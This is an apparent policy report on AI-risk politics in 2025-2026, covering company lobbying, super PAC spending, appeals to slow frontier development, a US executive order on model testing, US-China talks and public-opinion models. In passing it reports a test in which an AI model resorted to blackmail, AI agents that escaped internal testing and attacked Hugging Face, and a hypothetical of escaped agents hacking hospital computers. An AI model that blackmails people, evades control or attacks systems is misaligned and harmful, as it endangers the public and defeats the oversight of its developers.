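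OpenAI continued to warn about the technology's risks. In June 2025 Altman wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the takeoff toward superintelligence had started and that developers needed to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) before spreading the technology widely. In November the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that the whole field might have to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. It raised the danger of recursive self-improvement again in a December post, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

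OpenAI's November text offers one way to reconcile the warnings with the lobbying. The company wanted very few new rules for existing AI and much closer cooperation with governments on superintelligence. That position is coherent, but someone would have to decide when the second stage has begun, and OpenAI didn't specify who would decide or what the threshold would be. A company that expects superintelligence within a few years also has a reason to want the agency Altman proposed in 2023 in place before it is needed.

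By June 2026 OpenAI had moved part of the way back. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it published a policy blueprint that called for compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models but said the evaluators should not be able to "approve or block deployments". Two months later it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training, but it was still asking for less than a licence.

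### Anthropic and binding rules

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. On 5 June he argued against the moratorium in a New York Times article that opened with the test in which his company's own model resorted to blackmail. He called a ten-year ban on state laws "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. He wrote that such a law could then replace the states' laws. Anthropic thus objected only to preemption without a federal law to replace the states' laws, much as Marsha Blackburn and the Republican governors did.

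Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would have preferred a federal law. The endorsement put it at odds with OpenAI and most of the industry's lobbyists. But the law's requirements were modest, and Anthropic already published a safety framework.

Anthropic had been less supportive of stricter bills. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove a planned new regulator from SB 1047, along with penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they weakened the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised New York's RAISE Act as too broad and said its fines could hurt smaller companies.

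Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass but doesn't mention Clark's objections. New York had cut the fines in RAISE to a tenth of their original size by the time it became law.

In the same essay, Amodei explained why he had asked only for transparency in 2025. Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks, and few policymakers would have accepted more. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had changed this, and he now wanted AI regulated like aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could then block the model's release.

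The explanation is more credible because it matches what Anthropic said about SB 1047 at the time. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which grew from a small laboratory into an industry leader during the years when binding rules seemed premature.

### Sacks's accusation and other explanations

In an October 2025 essay, Clark compared AI to a mysterious creature and admitted he was afraid. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company bends regulation to serve itself, usually at its competitors' expense. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

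Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, agreed with much of Trump's action plan, and had no interest in harming start-ups, thousands of which were its customers. He also said that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This slightly overstated the exemption, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties under the law, though they face no fines.

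The charge that Anthropic wanted to shut out start-ups is therefore weak. A company with that goal would have asked for rules with high fixed costs and no revenue threshold. Anthropic also did not cause the "frenzy", since Scott Wiener was writing frontier AI bills before the company endorsed one, and most state AI bills dealt with other subjects. It is harder to dismiss the milder accusation that Anthropic benefits from rules based on its existing practices, which cost it little and oblige OpenAI, Google and Meta to catch up. Amodei is open about wanting competitors to catch up, which he calls a "race to the top". Whether this counts as regulatory capture depends mostly on whether the practices make AI safer.

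Another explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026, full of references to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", read partly as "a positioning statement". The investor Roger McNamee had said much the same about the whole industry. If they were right, companies would talk about catastrophe and oppose any rule that burdened them. This fairly describes OpenAI in 2025, but it describes Anthropic less well. Warnings also create legal risks that ordinary advertising does not, because anyone who sues the company can quote them in court.

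The leaders may instead have believed what they said and feared that a more careful company would lose to a less careful one. They would then favour rules that bind every company and refuse to slow down alone. Anthropic behaved this way. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain, because the federal licences Altman had once proposed would have restrained all its American rivals equally. Only Chinese developers would have escaped them, and OpenAI based its March 2025 argument on China. Its conduct that year fits both the marketing explanation and a sincere fear of Chinese competition, and nothing it published shows which is correct. A better test is whether a company accepts a loss that its rivals do not share, but there were hardly any examples of this before autumn 2026.

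### The super PACs

Company founders and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. They modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who favoured regulation and rewarding those who did not.

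Meta set up its own political committees, announcing one for California in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September for races in other states. It chose state politics because state legislatures were passing AI laws while Congress was not. Tallies of spending on Congress therefore leave out most of that effort.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded the Public First network some months after Leading the Future began, to counter it and support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. Such a donation can still help a campaign because it frees other donors' money.

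OpenAI itself did not donate to Leading the Future, and in June 2026 it said that it neither directed the group nor knew about its activities. That week, people discovered that the network was running fake social media accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist who posted violent rhetoric. The group's nonprofit arm called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor. When reporters asked Altman about Brockman's donations, he spoke of a need to "fight back" against OpenAI's competitors. Transformer noted that Leading the Future is older than the network Anthropic supports.

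### The Bores race and the general election

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

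Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future presumably wanted to keep him out of Congress, and other legislators may have noticed that it got this result. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between regulation and no regulation. Bores's supporters had also outspent the network attacking him by almost two to one, which makes it hard to blame his defeat on the attacks alone.

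The networks then became much more cautious. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

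Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while Leading the Future could point to Bores's defeat and a long list of winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explained that such a list means little because the crypto and AI committees won every safe race, but in competitive races most of their money went to losers. Fairshake's spokesman, for example, claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White showed that the committee had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

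Public First's claim also has problems. It had lost the race on which the two AI networks spent the most, and most Republicans backed by either network probably lost in large part because of the national swing to the Democrats. Altman, who was on the donors' side, gave better evidence of failure when he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left, which was enough for it to try again.

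### Appeals to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Clark and Marina Favaro reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May. They thought AI might soon design its own successors, and wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

Clark and Favaro said a pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, each with a way to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what should trigger a pause and what should end it. Clark and Favaro expected that Anthropic would stop if the others verifiably did. They argued that a pause by one company would achieve much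 less, because it would mainly change which company was ahead.

A sincere company afraid of its rivals would write almost exactly this. But it also required nothing of Anthropic, since nobody could meet the conditions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported some of the doubts. Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

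In late July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The commentator Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, while Clark reports about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*. Clark lists chief scientists from several companies and Anthropic's chief executive among the signatories.

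The employees asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract signatures from people who disagreed about how soon a slowdown would be necessary. The same week, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate an agreement among themselves on the pace of development, with outside verification, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments.

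In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, saying that the industry must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

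He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. Now he thought that even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
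- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down by no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

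Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described how three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose AI company had become part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Zuckerberg was not among the three. Berkowitz thought Musk had not joined any earlier call for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023.

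Sacks, who had left his White House post, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had a similar suspicion, although he agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was about to sell shares and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He did not think the industry should police itself. A limit on speed tends to preserve the leader's position, but it would also reduce the advantage of a company whose models already write most of its code.

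### What the companies did next

Altman announced his most costly decision in an interview on the day Amodei's essay was published. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because OpenAI was also facing subpoenas from dozens of attorneys general, which would have made 2026 a bad year to approach investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale.

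On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and did not require companies to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

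On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed a law that would include risk assessments, audits and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, which would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which Amodei said could grow. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

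If a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers using the previous model for less than a sixth of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always be one generation behind. The legal proposal could therefore slow self-improvement noticeably, while the voluntary version would hardly slow it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the voluntary version so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks.

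Anthropic's other step, probably the greater sacrifice, was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. This comes closest to answering Sacks's dare, since Anthropic delayed its own product with no promise that its rivals would do the same. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November, although the evaluators might be able to. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

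In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause in AI development. In November, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

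## Whether the concern reached heads of government

Companies could not carry out most of Amodei's plan for slowing AI without the cooperation of governments, and above all of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. By the end of 2025, Trump had shown no public sign of wanting to slow AI. Within a year he had signed an order on testing frontier models, begun talks on AI with China, and agreed with Xi that the technology needed at least "minimum guardrails".

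Some of these steps are stronger evidence of a change of mind than others, because they demand much more of a leader. New wording takes almost no effort, and a leader can abandon it at the next press conference. A new procedure, such as a testing programme or a hotline, takes staff and money, and officials may keep using it after the leader has lost interest. A binding rule exposes someone to a penalty, so it usually meets resistance, and a leader who imposes one anyway accepts some political loss.

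### The White House at the end of 2025

Trump's main advisers on AI in 2025 were David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios. Sacks had dismissed the "Doomer narratives", Krishnan had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and Kratsios had supported the moratorium. In Paris, JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Brad Littlejohn told Axios in November that some White House staff shared his worries about AI companies, but that the people the president listened to did not.

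The 2025 Action Plan addressed severe risk by proposing evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and research on controlling AI. But in December Trump formally directed officials to challenge state AI laws.

By autumn 2026, Krishnan and Sacks had left their White House posts, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had become the administration's most prominent voice on AI risk in relations with China. He probably took on this role because the subject came up in trade talks he was already leading, so it is weak evidence that Trump had sought a more worried adviser.

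### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump backed away from one executive order on AI safety shortly before he signed another, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order he signed on 2 June sets up a review of new models before their release. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how it is meant to work:

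- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities.
- A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The government invites the developer to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before release.
- Officials and the developer choose partners who also get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before attackers can use the model.

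A developer can decline the invitation without breaking the law. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still take part. Trump also prohibited officials from creating a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, it could warn the developer and the operators, but the order would not give it the power to stop the release.

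The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that tended to deceive its developer, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. The review is also tied to release. The models that attacked Hugging Face the next month were still in internal testing, so even a developer that cooperated fully could have had the same accident before officials saw the model.

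Much of the rest of the order is about defence. Trump told agencies to secure federal computer systems, and the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Penalties fall on people who misuse AI rather than the companies that develop it, since he told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting AI-assisted hacking under existing statutes, including the use of AI agents to get data illegally.

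Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach, while Greenberg Traurig thought it kept regulation permissive. Both are partly right. The president had accepted that officials should examine some models before the public could use them, which is more than Vance or Sacks had conceded in 2025, but not that officials should be able to act on what they found.

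### Why Trump signed it

The capabilities of new models were probably the main cause. According to Cameron, the draft that Trump abandoned was partly inspired by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. The order he signed fits that explanation, since it concentrates on hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming. A year earlier, Howard Lutnick had told the federal testing centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate. A tester can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in, but cannot show loss of control of a future system in the same way.

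The timing is the best argument that political pressure influenced Trump. On 18 May more than 60 of his allies asked him in a letter to vet powerful models, and he signed 15 days later. But officials were already debating whether to test models when the letter appeared, and Trump ruled out the compulsory testing and government approval that its signatories wanted. He also left out most of the subjects that had united the moratorium's opponents in 2025, such as children, jobs and copyright.

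Trump's allies may still have made it easier for him to sign an order on AI safety. Steve Bannon and others had asked for something stricter, so he could expect less opposition from his own supporters. No public evidence shows that he reasoned this way.

The order may also have been partly a delayed result of the Action Plan. The plan was mostly about winning the AI race, but it had already proposed evaluating frontier models for national security, so officials who wanted testing after Mythos did not have to devise a new policy or adopt one of Joe Biden's.

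### The framework since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 3 August and invited companies to discuss it the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents. The White House then decided not to publish the framework.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many models officials have examined, how long they had them, or whether any company changed a model as a result. Without those details, the public cannot tell whether the reviews are thorough or a formality, and neither can Congress unless officials brief its members. Classifying the tests is reasonable, since publishing what the NSA looks for could help attackers, but it is less clear why the whole framework had to be secret.

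Some evidence, such as OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, suggests that the government's requests have had an effect. A company may find it hard to refuse even a polite request because the government buys AI, controls chip exports and can sue. That makes the arrangement stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. But it depends on officials wanting to use their influence, and there is no published standard to which companies and officials can hold each other.

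### The Washington summit

Trump hosted Xi in Washington for three days in late September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face hack and two weeks after Amodei said the industry must slow down. The two sides had discussed AI the weekend before, during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

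ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi said in his opening remarks that both countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure AI was "always under human control". Trump had told reporters in Ireland earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." At the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Days after Xi left, Trump signed his voluntary accord with six AI companies.

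The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. The United States calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the exchange will take place "in November 2026". Both refer to the "next" exchange, so they seem to count the talks before the summit as the first.

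The dialogue's American name is misleading, because the dialogue is about AI in general, not specifically about systems that greatly outperform humans. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun to call the whole technology "super intelligence", or SI. A menu of top priorities on The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) includes "Lead the World in SI", which is the same aim that the 2025 Action Plan set for "AI". A count of the president's mentions of superintelligence in 2025 and 2026 would show a dramatic rise, but most of it would have nothing to do with concern about losing control.

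Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Its source was the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's text does not use the term, so if Xi did agree to it, his officials did not use it publicly.

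Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

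### What the incident channel could do

If AI agents that an American company was testing escaped and began breaking into hospital computers in China, officials in Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington explaining that it was an accident, and how to recognise the agents, could prevent retaliation and help China stop them. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the comparison makes most sense in this situation.

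The message would depend on details that neither government had publicly settled. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify or what one side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. California's law, despite its gaps, did define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

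A hotline between two governments is also of limited use if the American government doesn't know that an accident has happened. No federal law requires a developer to report that it has lost control of a model. The developer itself may find out late, as California's attorney general says OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack.

Chinese commentators seemed to see the same gap. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that it had spoken to people involved in China's negotiations and set out three subjects for November. The governments would first discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one failed to report. The third subject was a wider discussion of AI governance in which more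 countries could be heard. The account had also interviewed California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust with China first while Washington moved slowly.

That agenda was more specific than anything the White House published, but it came from a social media account, not from the Chinese government, whose spokespeople were much vaguer. On 28 September Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China was willing to keep talking to the United States and that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

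### Shenzhen, and whether the dialogue met

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The remark was notable from a member of Trump's cabinet because it implied that developers should test models before release and that America could learn from how China does it.

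On 16 November, at the start of the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. The same day, Mao was asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. She said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (曾 [Zeng], 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

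Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress SI and would not allow them, which is compatible with his support for guardrails if those guardrails are very limited.

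Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The narrower promise would let a general order an offensive and leave machines to choose thousands of targets, which the broader one would rule out. Depending on what "involved" means, even the broader promise may fall short of the ban on autonomous weapons that the Vatican had requested in January 2025.

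It is less clear whether the dialogue itself took place. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still had a caption listing the next exchange as due that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or counted the leaders' own conversation as the session. Abiri argued that, since the two countries had agreed to talk about risks, they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

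### Warnings from Beijing and London

China's official language on AI became much stronger in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

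A party journal prints such claims deliberately, so the essay is good evidence that the idea had become acceptable at a high level, but weaker evidence of what Xi himself believes. China also has a diplomatic reason to sound worried, because it wants the UN to lead on AI governance and benefits when Washington looks reckless by comparison. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those laws penalised developers who lost control of a model, they would be much better evidence than the essay.

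On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction, and asked other countries to agree that humans must always remain in control. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

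Burnham's concern was less new than Trump's guardrails, because Rishi Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit and Peter Kyle had told Parliament in February 2025 that Britain could not ignore risks from the models themselves. Burnham's warning was more urgent than Kyle's, and it came from a prime minister, as Sunak's support for the subject had in 2023. Burnham did not propose a British law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The government had said in early 2025 that it still intended to legislate.

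A practical argument for his order of events is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could do little to restrain them. But British rules would then have to wait for agreement among the G20, which includes the United States, and Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI only two months earlier.

### Words, procedures and rules

| Step | Kind of change | Whom it binds |
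|---|---|---|
| US order on frontier models, June 2026 | Procedure | No developer |
| US testing framework, August | Procedure, unpublished | No developer, as far as is publicly known |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Procedure, with no publicly known use so far | Nobody |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Wording | Nobody |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Wording | Nobody, unless the armed forces write it into their rules |
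| US limits on China's access to chips, November | Binding rule | Chip sellers and data centres |
| *Qiushi* essay, November | Wording | Nobody |
| Chinese pledge to speed up AI laws, November | Wording | Nobody until the laws pass |
| Manchester Compact, November | Wording | Nobody |
| British Cabinet committee, November | Procedure | Nobody |

The procedures are the best evidence that concern had reached heads of government. In 2025 neither Trump nor his advisers had asked companies to show officials a model before release, but a year later officials had a system for companies to do so. Littlejohn's description of the White House was therefore out of date by the summer, at least on cyberattacks. It may still have been accurate on loss of control, since Trump called the employees' warnings of September 2026 a hoax and never cited loss of control as a reason for giving anything up.

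The one binding rule in the table was meant to keep China behind. Bessent said so in November, when he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Amodei had argued that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so by extending America's lead, the rule could also give Trump more room for a pause if he ever wanted one.

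## What models of public attention and opinion predict

Politicians have more reason to act on AI when voters care about it, so public opinion will partly determine how long the concern of 2025 and 2026 lasts. Two models describe how that opinion might change. In economist Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, public alarm about a problem rises, then fades as people realize what solving it would require. In political scientist Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, public demand for more of a policy falls as government supplies more of it and rises as government supplies less.

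Downs's model explains salience, the weight people give an issue compared with others, while Wlezien's explains opinion, specifically whether people want more or less of a policy than they have. Someone can believe for years that AI needs stricter rules but give the issue little weight when voting and choose a candidate based on food prices.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was trying to work out how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. He thought that public attention to most domestic problems followed a regular cycle of excitement and boredom more than it followed the state of the problem. The cycle has five stages:

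1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, make the public notice. People are frightened but also confident that society can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices, because the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog, for example, but drivers value the mobility.
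4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a threatening thought, and others get bored. A newer issue usually takes their attention.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest revives only now and then, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected only some problems to go through this cycle, generally those with three characteristics, at least to some degree. A minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The suffering results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Finally, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is.

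### AI risk in the cycle

Until 2025, AI risk followed the cycle fairly closely. Before 2023, those who worried about it were mostly researchers. The open letters in spring 2023 and the Bletchley summit that autumn brought alarm, along with confidence that voluntary promises and new testing institutes would help manage the danger. In 2024 and 2025, discussion turned to the costs of regulation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Vance warned in Paris that early rules could kill an industry, and the White House argued that regulation would help China.

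However, politicians and companies made most of the complaints about these costs. Downs described a public that slowly discovers what a solution would require of it, but hardly any voters had given up anything for AI safety by 2025. The shift toward competition therefore resembles his third and fourth stages more among elites than among the public.

His account of what survives a decline in attention fits better. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes but kept them, and Yoshua Bengio's team kept publishing. Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle and found that government organisational activity on an issue peaks when public concern is highest or immediately afterwards. The institutes, created in 2023, match that pattern. Some activity in late 2026, such as Britain's new Cabinet committee, appears to match it too, but New York's AI office came from a law the state passed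 before the alarm that September.

AI meets two of Downs's three conditions but so far has not met the third. A minority suffers most of the present harm, including families of children whom chatbots have hurt, people who lose work, and people who live near data centres. A catastrophe could harm everyone, but most people have no daily reminder of that risk. AI also benefits a powerful industry and many ordinary users, who would lose some of those benefits if its development slowed. But AI has not become dull, because companies keep releasing more capable models, and some of those models have broken into other organisations' computers. If such events continue, the public may take much longer to get bored of AI than of a problem like poor public transport.

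The cycle is hard to test because Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, and he allowed for revivals after the decline. Autumn 2026 could count as a brief revival, the start of a second cycle, or a late part of the discovery stage that began in 2023. The model predicts more clearly that the alarm will end and attention will fall, even if the problem remains unsolved.

### The thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that signals for more heat when a room is colder than the setting and stops once the room is warm enough. He wrote the public's relative preference, R, as the difference between the level of policy it wants, P*, and the level it has, P:

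R = P* − P

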